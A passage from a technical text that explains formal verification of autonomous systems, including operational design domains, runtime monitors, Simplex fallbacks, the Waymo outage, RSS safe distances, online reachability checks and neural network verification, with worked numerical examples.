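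A better environment model would not have prevented the deadlock, because no unusual event in space caused it. Other problems did come from wrong assumptions about the environment. The Remote Agent's planner was tested on the assumption that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take over an hour. In a second flight test that week, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, which left the Remote Agent with an incorrect record of the spacecraft. The error was harmless, but a proof about the agent's decisions does not rule out errors of this kind.

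### A parking assistant's domain as a formula

Developers of driverless cars state many of their assumptions in an operational design domain (ODD). Formally, an ODD is a predicate, a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each set of conditions c. A proof about the car then has the form "property φ holds for as long as ODD(c) is true".

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that translates such domains from a readable list into logic for a solver. Their example is a parking assistant that works in spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, but not if the surface has puddles or snow and the space is on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane:

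ODD = (length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ partly in lane))

Suppose the car finds a 13-metre space on a curve, on a snowy shoulder. The first bracket is true. The part after ¬ is also true, because the space is on a shoulder and there is snow, so its negation is false and the whole formula is false. The solver finds that the situation and the domain cannot both hold, so the assistant must not park there.

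A few variations on this example show what the formula does with other conditions. The length and the curve stay the same.

| Surface | Location | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Shoulder | Outside the domain |
| Snow | Marked bay | Inside the domain |
| Ice | Shoulder | Inside the domain |
| Not stated | Shoulder | A solution exists |

The formula permits ice because it excludes only puddles and snow. A list of forbidden conditions permits whatever its author forgot to include. If the author instead listed the permitted surfaces, such as dry and damp asphalt, the formula would reject ice, oil and any other unlisted surface. This is the safer default, although it will sometimes keep the car out of harmless places.

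The last row shows a different problem. If the surface is unknown, the solver can assign a value that makes the formula true, such as "dry", and report success. To establish that the car is certainly inside the domain, the developer has to check whether the known facts also allow it to be outside. Here they do, because the surface could be snow, so the car should not park.

Neither precaution helps with a condition that has no variable in the formula, such as a cable hanging across the parking space. Seshia and colleagues raised this difficulty about listing the variables of city traffic, and translation into logic does not reduce it. The solver also cannot detect whether a camera has misclassified ice as a wet road, because it checks only the description it receives.

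The solver handles long lists of situations well. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against a domain with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. A solver can also detect a domain that contradicts itself and therefore permits no situation.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a property or an assumption still holds. Dennis explains how to use one description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor, so that both always rely on the same assumptions.

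One example is a cruise control agent that receives four yes-or-no reports: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. With no assumptions, the model checker tries all 16 combinations after each action. It needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove that, once the agent has believed it is safe to accelerate, it always returns to believing either that it is safe or that the car is braking. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe leaves 10 combinations, and reduced the proof to 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

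They also tested what happens when the assumption is false. The original program could overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. They removed this feature, which left the program correct only under the assumptions. In a motorway simulation, they let the driver accelerate at any time, and the monitor raised a warning when the driver broke the assumption.

Not every assumption can be monitored. The satellite proofs assume that a requested plan *eventually* arrives. This is a liveness property, so a monitor can never establish that it has been violated, however long it runs. The engineer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within ten seconds", and then prove the result again with the stronger assumption. A monitor also checks only what the sensors report. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting that it is safe to accelerate, the reports can satisfy the assumptions while the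 car gets dangerously close to a lorry.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Dennis leaves open what should follow an alarm, but mentions recording it, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a precise version of the fail-safe mode. An unverified, complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A verified switch selects which one is in control. The switch takes control away from the complex controller altogether, whereas a shield corrects individual actions.

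Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller provably keeps the system safe. The complex controller may keep control only if no action it could take before the next opportunity to switch would move the system out of R. If the system starts in R, it stays there whatever the complex controller does, so the proof doesn't need to cover that controller's code.

In the water tank example from the comparison of environments, the water warms by at most 2 °C a minute, and only when the heater is on. Suppose a neural network controls the heater and the water must never exceed 90 °C. The simple controller turns the heater off. If the switch reads the temperature every minute and hands control to the simple controller as soon as a reading is above 88 °C, the water never exceeds 90 °C, whatever the network outputs.

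This guarantee needs timely detection. If the heater can stay on for three minutes after the water passes the threshold, the water can warm by 6 °C, so the threshold must be 84 °C. A delay of d minutes requires a threshold of 90 − 2d °C. A longer delay therefore narrows the temperature range in which the complex controller can operate, and if the delay has no limit, the complex controller cannot safely operate at any temperature.

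The fallback must also be safe for as long as it is in use. If the water also has to stay above 60 °C, turning off the heater is safe only until the water cools to that temperature, so the design needs a simple controller that can also keep the water hot enough.

Deep Space 1 had a similar safeguard. Nayak and colleagues describe a "safety net" that let either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection disable the Remote Agent with a single command. This suited a spacecraft far from any obstacle. After the deadlock, the spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and the team had time to collect information before stopping the experiment. A car in traffic has much less time, so some designs check each planned manoeuvre before the car begins it.

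### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point and that videos showed several taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

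According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo does not report how many crossings failed or were delayed, so the 7,000 figure does not give a success rate.

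This account is consistent with an assumption that a car asking for help gets a prompt answer. Waymo says that its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. But such an assumption can fail quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every 100 minutes of driving, about 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If each needs help every 10 minutes of driving, 100 requests a minute arrive at first, and the queue grows until about 600 cars are stopped, each waiting about 15 minutes.

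A proof about one car would not reveal this. It could correctly establish that the car clears a junction with failed traffic lights if its request for help is answered within, say, 20 seconds. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times, so the assumption holds for nearly all of them. During a power cut, many cars may need help at once, just as fog affects two sensors at once, and answers may then take longer than the proof assumes.

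The two conditions of Simplex can be applied to this event whatever the internal design of Waymo's software. The cars evidently recognised many of the dark signals. The system also needed to detect the growing delay in the answers in time, and no single car could observe that delay in full. A monitor on response times across the whole fleet could have raised an alarm while most cars were still able to leave the road. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, but by its own account it did so as the outage persisted and officials were urging residents to stay off the streets.

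The fallback is the larger problem. A stationary car satisfies a specification that says only "do not drive into anything", but it immediately violates "do not block the junction". Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses this in terms of the "minimal risk condition", the state that a highly automated car must reach by itself when it cannot continue its trip. Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a state. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

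Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others. A car that stopped as its fallback became part of the other cars' environment and might have left them no room to pull over. Stopping can therefore be an acceptable fallback for one car but fail when a hundred cars do it. Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith speculated that the cause might have been lost wireless connections or poor management of the queue. Waymo's account of a backlog is closer to the second explanation, but it does not establish whether better management would have been enough.

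Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but the cars now rely less on the assumption that an answer will come promptly and more on the assumption that they can judge for themselves when it is safe to go, which the confirmations were there to check.

Other disruptions followed in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. In November, California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after what the company called "construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A day later, Waymo paused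 its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A developer can name crowds, roadworks and floods in an operational design domain years in advance, but the car still has to recognise them early enough to stop somewhere harmless.

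## Proofs about distance and braking on the road

Whether a car can stop in time depends on distances, speeds and braking forces, which vary continuously. A model checker could visit all 81 states of the nine-cell floor, but it can't visit every position on even one metre of road, because there are infinitely many. If a modeller divided the road into five-metre cells, the model would be too coarse for a proof about braking, because two cars in neighbouring cells could be touching or almost ten metres apart.

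### Modes and motion

A car combines this continuous motion with software that switches between modes, such as following a lane and braking in an emergency. The combination can fail even if each part works. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless vehicle with three sensible components. A planner drew the path. A safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a tight turn towards a concrete barrier, the wheels turned too slowly to follow the path, so the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of a junction.

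A hybrid automaton models systems of this kind with finitely many modes, a law in each mode for how certain quantities change over time, and conditions for switching between modes. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank with a valve. The water level falls by 2 to 4 cm a second when the valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm a second when it is in the other. A state consists of the valve's position and the water level, and a typical safety question is whether the level can ever reach the brim.

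No algorithm can answer such questions for every hybrid automaton. Henzinger and colleagues showed that the problem is undecidable even for finite automata with some clocks and a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause. Their proof uses the continuous variables to represent the counters of an abstract machine, much as the proof about teams whose members come and go used agents to represent counters.

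They also found a large class of automata for which an algorithm always gives an answer. Every quantity in these automata changes at a rate within a fixed range, as the water level does. The automaton may never compare two quantities with different ranges, and whenever a quantity's range changes, the automaton must set that quantity to a new value. The last condition excludes most physical systems, because the water level doesn't jump when someone turns the valve, and a car's position doesn't jump when it brakes.

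Undecidability means that no single method works for all cases, but properties of a particular system can still be proved. The heated water tank discussed earlier also has infinitely many states, and a two-sentence argument was enough to show that it never gets too hot. For harder systems, verifiers compute a set that contains every reachable state, and possibly some unreachable ones, instead of the exact set.

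### Enclosing every possible motion

A reachable set contains all the states a system can get to from a given set of starting states within a given time. Verification tools usually compute an over-approximation of it, so a "safe" verdict is reliable for that length of time, but an alarm may be false.

*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys the main method for computing a set that contains every state a system can reach. The method divides time into short steps and computes such a set for the first step. It then moves the set forward one step according to the equations of motion, enlarges it to cover disturbances and approximation error, and repeats. The resulting sets also cover the moments between steps, which a simulation can miss.

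The enclosures can accumulate errors. Suppose a tool can store only upright squares, and the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square around a tilted one has twice its area, so the tool's square doubles in area at each step. After eight steps the true square is back in its original position, but the tool's square has 2⁸ = 256 times the area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect and can avoid it for linear systems by reordering the calculation.

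The true set of positions that another car could reach grows with time because its driver can choose what to do, and better algorithms can't prevent this. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² but not reverse. The table gives the length of the stretch of road where the front of the car could be.

| Time from now | No speed limit | Limit of 50 km/h |
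|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m | 5 m |
| 2 seconds | 20 m | 16 m |
| 4 seconds | 70 m | 44 m |
| 6 seconds | 140 m | 72 m |

If the driver may also change lanes, the set spreads sideways. With a few cars nearby, the sets soon cover the whole road, and every manoeuvre of the driverless car appears to risk a collision. One remedy may be to assume that the other driver obeys the speed limit, which nearly halves the stretch after six seconds (last column). Looking only a few seconds ahead helps even more.

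### How much distance is enough?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They aim to prove that a car will never cause a collision, not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by others, cannot stop them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying off the road. They base their idea of cause on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others.

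Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. To find out how much distance this requires, suppose that a car at speed v_f brakes as hard as b_max, and that a second car follows it at speed v_r. The second car responds after a time ρ. In the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time, so it travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder. A car that brakes at b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the second car travels at most another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min), while the first car travels at least v_f²/(2·b_max). The safe distance is the difference:

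d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

The formula compares only where the cars stop, but it also rules out an earlier collision. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on. The gap therefore either shrinks throughout or grows and then shrinks, so it is smallest at the beginning or at the end.

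For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking.

| Situation | b_min | b_max | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| Wet road, only the follower loses grip | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62 m |
| Wet road, both cars lose a quarter of their braking | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 54 m |
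| Dry road, front car stops instantly | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 68 m |

If the follower stays 43 m behind the front car on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits the front car at about 39 km/h.

To keep a car safe for a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a "proper response" to the safe distance. When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower accelerates by no more than a for the time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Once stopped, it stays where it is while the gap is unsafe. By the definition of d, no collision can happen during such an episode, and the next episode begins from a safe gap. As with the two robots that take turns, this induction covers a run of any length.

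The proof deals with one pair of cars at a time. A car with ten others around it calculates ten limits on its acceleration and obeys the strictest, which satisfies all of them. The work grows in proportion to the number of cars, so there is no state-space explosion. Treating each pair separately depends on a careful choice of rules. It would no longer be possible if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

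*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof that cars obeying the car-following rule never collide. The proof covers motion along the lane and was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so the result applies to the program too.

### Proving that someone else is to blame

Under the theorem's assumptions, a car that follows the rules causes no collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a set of checkable conditions than a way of driving. Any software, including a neural network, can choose the car's actions as long as the car obeys the conditions. If every road user obeyed them, there would be no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

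Somebody has to choose the numbers that the proof assumes. The follower cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, and if that car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. A very high b_max would cover every car but waste much of the road. At 20 m/s, with cars five metres long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43 m, but about 980 with gaps of 68 m, the distance needed if the front car might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

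That would settle what a driver may legally assume, but it would not limit how quickly cars actually slow down. A car that hits a stationary lorry decelerates faster than any permitted b_max, and the car behind it may then crash despite having kept the required distance. Measurements can show how often such cases occur. Althoff and colleagues describe conformance checking, in which engineers test whether a model allows every behaviour they have recorded from the real system. This can reveal that a bound is too low, but it can't prove that no future car will exceed the bound.

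*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) contrasts two extreme assumptions about other drivers. If all other drivers might want to hit the car, the model predicts a collision every few seconds in dense traffic. If they all obey traffic rules perfectly, driving is easy to verify, but real drivers break the rules. RSS takes a middle position by requiring a car to allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but not every possible mistake.

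Defenders of RSS can reply that human drivers rely on the same assumptions, and that a car that allowed for every possibility could not drive at all. This answers the question of liability well, but it does little to protect a passenger whose car is hit by a drunk driver. However, one of the five common-sense rules behind RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, so the car is not allowed to ignore the mistakes of others.

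Another of the five rules requires care where visibility is limited. A car can meet it by assuming that something may be standing just beyond the road it can see. With the values from the dry-road example, a car that sees 30 m into a bend must travel at no more than about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, to stop within that distance. The rule covers hidden objects without specifying what they are, but the car still needs accurate sensors for everything in full view.

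### A new proof for every manoeuvre

The rule for following another car covers one kind of situation, and city driving involves many. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that even if engineers grouped similar situations together, there would be too many to verify in advance. They propose online verification, in which the car checks each planned movement while it drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had tried an earlier version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

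*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2020) reports the most detailed road tests. In its method, any planner can propose a comfortable movement based on what other road users will most likely do. A second program computes every place that each of them could legally reach, and finds the last moment on the planned path at which the car can still avoid all those places. It then plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts at that moment, such as braking to a standstill or swerving into the next lane.

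The car may begin the planned movement only if this calculation succeeds. While it drives the first part, it repeats the process with new measurements. If it finds a new fail-safe manoeuvre in time, it continues. Otherwise, it carries out the previous one. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and at each later step it has either a new verified plan or the rest of an old one. This is again a proof by induction, so checks that each cover a few seconds together cover a drive of any length. The Simplex design is similar, but here the car computes a new fallback several times a second.

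A fail-safe manoeuvre must also end in a state that remains safe, such as following another car at a safe distance. Pek and Althoff calculate this distance with nearly the same formula as RSS, but they assume that the car does not accelerate during the response time, which would reduce the 43 m in the example to 35 m. They also allow the car to swerve if the next lane is free. With the settings of their test car, a car travelling at 12.5 m/s needs about 23 m to brake for a stationary object but about 15 m to swerve around it, so it can wait longer before it intervenes.

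Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and steered the BMW from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car at about 10 m/s, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, a car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW remained safe in every experiment, and the checks took less than 40 milliseconds.

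These tests are good evidence that a real car can follow the computed manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence about traffic, because the car that cut in existed only in the BMW's software. In a third experiment, the pedestrian was a foam figure standing beside the lane. The car's sensors detected its actual position, but its steps into the road were simulated.

### Six thousand checks near Munich

A method that intervenes constantly would be useless even if its proofs were sound, so Pek and Althoff tested how often their software would intervene. They recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route to Munich in afternoon traffic and later checked what the software would have done, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the planned movement. On the drive with the most interventions, the software found a new fail-safe manoeuvre in 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%). The remaining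 101 checks correspond to about 23 seconds of the 23-minute drive.

They then examined the 101 cases by hand. Their percentages work out to the following numbers.

| Reason for the intervention | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver followed another car too closely | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
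| The software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program that computes manoeuvres failed to find one | 14 | No |
| A car drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%, which is modest for an early system. Pek and Althoff also conclude that the method could drastically reduce accidents, but the recorded drive can't show this. The software didn't control the car, so nobody knows how the drivers behind would have reacted if the car had slowed down for no visible reason.

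A fallback that brakes more gently is also needed more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the car must predict others' movements until it has reached a safe state. Gentler braking takes longer, so the predicted regions grow larger and more plans fail the check. From 50 km/h, a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s², the compromise chosen in that work, and twice as long at 2 m/s².

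### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

A third of the interventions near Munich happened because the prediction included movements that right-of-way rules forbid, such as an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path. Formal traffic rules limit the prediction to regions that other cars could lawfully occupy, and they also define what the driverless car must do.

The duty to keep a safe distance, for instance, can take this form:

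G (ahead(b) ∧ ¬cut_in(b) → gap(b) ≥ d)

The gap to car b must be at least d whenever b is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in. The exception is necessary because a driver who cuts in can make the gap too short through no fault of the car behind. Whoever formalizes the rule has to specify how long "just" lasts, say three seconds, and how to calculate d, while a law can leave both to a judge.

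Such rules are hard to use for prediction because whether a car can lawfully reach a place depends on its earlier movements. If a sign forbids overtaking, a program could compute everywhere another car might go and then delete the states in which it is overtaking, but this leaves the places it could reach only by having overtaken earlier. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a method that checks the whole movement against the rule. In an example with a no-passing sign, the method produced a smaller region that still contains all lawful behaviour, which leaves the driverless car more room.

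Written rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two Singapore driving handbooks, one advising a gap of one metre when passing a parked car and the other forbidding drivers to cross a solid double white line. If a car is parked beside such a line in a narrow lane, another car cannot pass it without breaking one of the rules. Waiting behind the parked car satisfies both rules, since both are safety properties, but the waiting car may never reach its destination. A developer has to decide which rule gives way, and that decision cannot be settled by proof.

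*MakSafe* (2026) introduces a framework for road-safety rules and reviews earlier work of this kind. Researchers have written motorway rules in temporal logic, built a rule monitor and verified it with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, and used formal traffic laws to generate tests that provoke violations. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) combine a logic solver with reachable sets to determine whether a car can repair a planned path that breaks a rule instead of planning a new one. They tested the method in simulators and on a real vehicle.

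### When a language model suggests the manoeuvre

Since the fail-safe method accepts plans from any source, the source can be a large language model. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, give the model a written description of the road, the car's state and the surrounding traffic. The model returns a ranked list of actions, each a pair such as "stop" and "stay in this lane". The software translates each pair into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules, and computes which states the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula φ and avoiding everyone else. It accepts the first pair for which

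R_k(φ) ≠ ∅ at every time step k up to the planning horizon

where R_k(φ) is the computed set and ∅ is the empty set. If no pair passes, or the model answers too late, the car uses a fail-safe manoeuvre. In simulations, Lin and colleagues report provably safe actions even in dense traffic, and lawful ones where possible.

R_k(φ) over-approximates the car's own options, so it is optimistic, whereas over-approximating the movements of other cars is cautious. If the set is empty, the car certainly has no lawful way to carry out the action, but if it is not empty, every state in it may still be unreachable. The planner still has to find a specific path, and the guarantee depends on that path and on the fail-safe manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues ran simulations both with all possible movements of other vehicles and with only the most likely ones, and note that the strength of the guarantee also depends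 on how accurate the predictions are.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same principle to roads with hidden areas. The car follows a "hopeful" plan only if it also has a fallback that is safe wherever other road users might go. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and the sets computed for other road users contain everything they can do. In practice, the planner uses traffic rules to limit these sets, so they may not cover a driver who ignores a red light.

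### A few bounds in place of a list

These methods treat each road user as a region that grows at a limited speed, so they don't need to list all the variables of a city street. A pedestrian's reasons for moving don't matter, as long as the pedestrian moves no faster than the model allows.

The short horizon also helps, because each proof has to cover only the few seconds until the car can reach a safe state. If a mattress falls off a lorry, no earlier prediction included it, but once the sensors detect it, the next check treats it as another region to avoid. If the mattress lands too close for the car to stop or swerve, the earlier proof does not cover that case, because it assumed that nothing would appear there.

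Choosing bounds has therefore replaced listing events as the difficulty. In the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, a brisk walk. Under this assumption, a pedestrian covers at most 6 m in three seconds, but a child who breaks into a run at 4 m/s can cover almost 12 m. Raising the limit to 4 m/s would include the child, but it would also double the distance the car must allow around everyone on the pavement, so the car would have to pass a busy bus stop much more slowly.

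## Proofs about neural networks that read camera images

A limit on how fast pedestrians move is useful only if the car can locate them. Driverless cars use neural networks to do this. Such a network takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and computes, for example, a list of objects or the car's distance from the middle of its lane. A proof about the network needs a specification, and for many perception tasks nobody can write one.

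### No formula for a pedestrian

An obvious requirement is "if there is a pedestrian in the image, the network reports one". The second half is a simple condition on the network's output. The first half would have to be a condition on pixels, and nobody knows a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Pedestrians may carry umbrellas, push prams or stand half hidden behind a van, and a formula that covered all of them would already solve the problem engineers train the network to solve. Listing the images is also impossible, because a camera can produce far too many.

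Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property, local robustness. They take a photograph x₀ that a person has labelled and try to show that the network gives the same label to every image x that differs from it by at most ε in each colour value:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ label(x) = label(x₀)

This can be written as a formula over pixels because a person has supplied the part that no formula could express. However, it covers only images very close to one photograph. A typical ε is 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one brightness level, too little for most people to notice. Nightfall changes an image far more. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set wide enough to include the same street at night would also include images that no camera can produce.

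### Five numbers instead of pixels

The specification problem does not arise if a network receives a few measured quantities. The standard example is a family of 45 networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "no turn needed", and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

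For instance, an engineer can require that the advice is never "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. Each condition on the other aircraft is a range for one of the five inputs, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "no turn needed" has the lowest score. This step-wise check covers one piece of advice, not the flight that follows. It also assumes the five inputs are correct.

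*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that could check such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and searching for a counterexample is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, such patterns. Reluplex handles the linear parts first and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex can often ignore many of the units altogether.

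*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition still uses these networks, with four properties for all 45 and six more for one network each, a total of 186 checks. In 2026, three programs completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and, in the other 47, found a situation in which the network violates its specification.

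### Hard even with a single input

Deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network. A computer can quickly confirm a correct answer of "yes" if it receives the right hint, but a fast method for finding such answers would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none known. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the hint here is the pattern of units that are on, since a single linear program can then find the input. The paper that introduced Reluplex contained the first proof of NP-completeness, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in that proof.

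The problem is still hard for restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. Such a network can have many layers, and each layer can fold the input range over itself, which may double the number of straight segments in the output.

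These results concern the hardest networks, and the ACAS Xu checks show that trained networks can be much easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that it is unclear which natural assumptions would make the problem easy, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. A verifier can therefore use a method that gives a definite answer but may take exponential time, or a fast approximation that sometimes gives no answer.

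### Bound propagation by hand

The most successful approximation is bound propagation, which computes a range that a network's output cannot leave for a whole set of inputs. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how it works. Let the input x be the density of fog, from 0 to 1, and let the output y be the resulting steering error:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose an error of up to 0.6 in either direction is safe. An engineer who tests only clear air (x = 0) and the densest fog (x = 1) finds no error, because y = 0 − 0 = 0 in the first case and y = 1 − 1 = 0 in the second.

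Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁. Then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. Given these ranges, the difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1, so y must lie between −1 and 1.

This bound is safe because every step includes all the values that can occur, but it is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. For y to equal 1, h₁ would have to be 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ would have to be 0, which happens only if x is at most 0.5. The true error rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.

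Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.75, for example, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.75 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 0.75. The verifier bounds y this way for each piece and takes the worst result.

| Number of equal pieces | Bound on the error | Proves that the error is at most 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| 2 | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.75 | No |
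| 8 | −0.125 to 0.625 | No |
| 16 | −0.0625 to 0.5625 | Yes |

The verifier had to split the problem into 16 pieces to prove that the network was safe at every density between 0 and 1.

A widely used method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Over the whole range, h₂ is at least 0 and at most x. Since h₁ = x here, y is at least x − x = 0 and at most x, which is at most 1. The lower limit is now exact. A refinement, α-CROWN, also searches for better lines. It can use h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, which gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, the true maximum.

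Splitting the input range works well only with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a 925-digit number. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split individual ReLUs into their on and off cases, and only where the bounds are too loose.

### What the best verifiers can prove about images

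α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 competition, combines such splitting with bound propagation on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. The table shows its results on the ACAS Xu networks and several image tasks.

| Task | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
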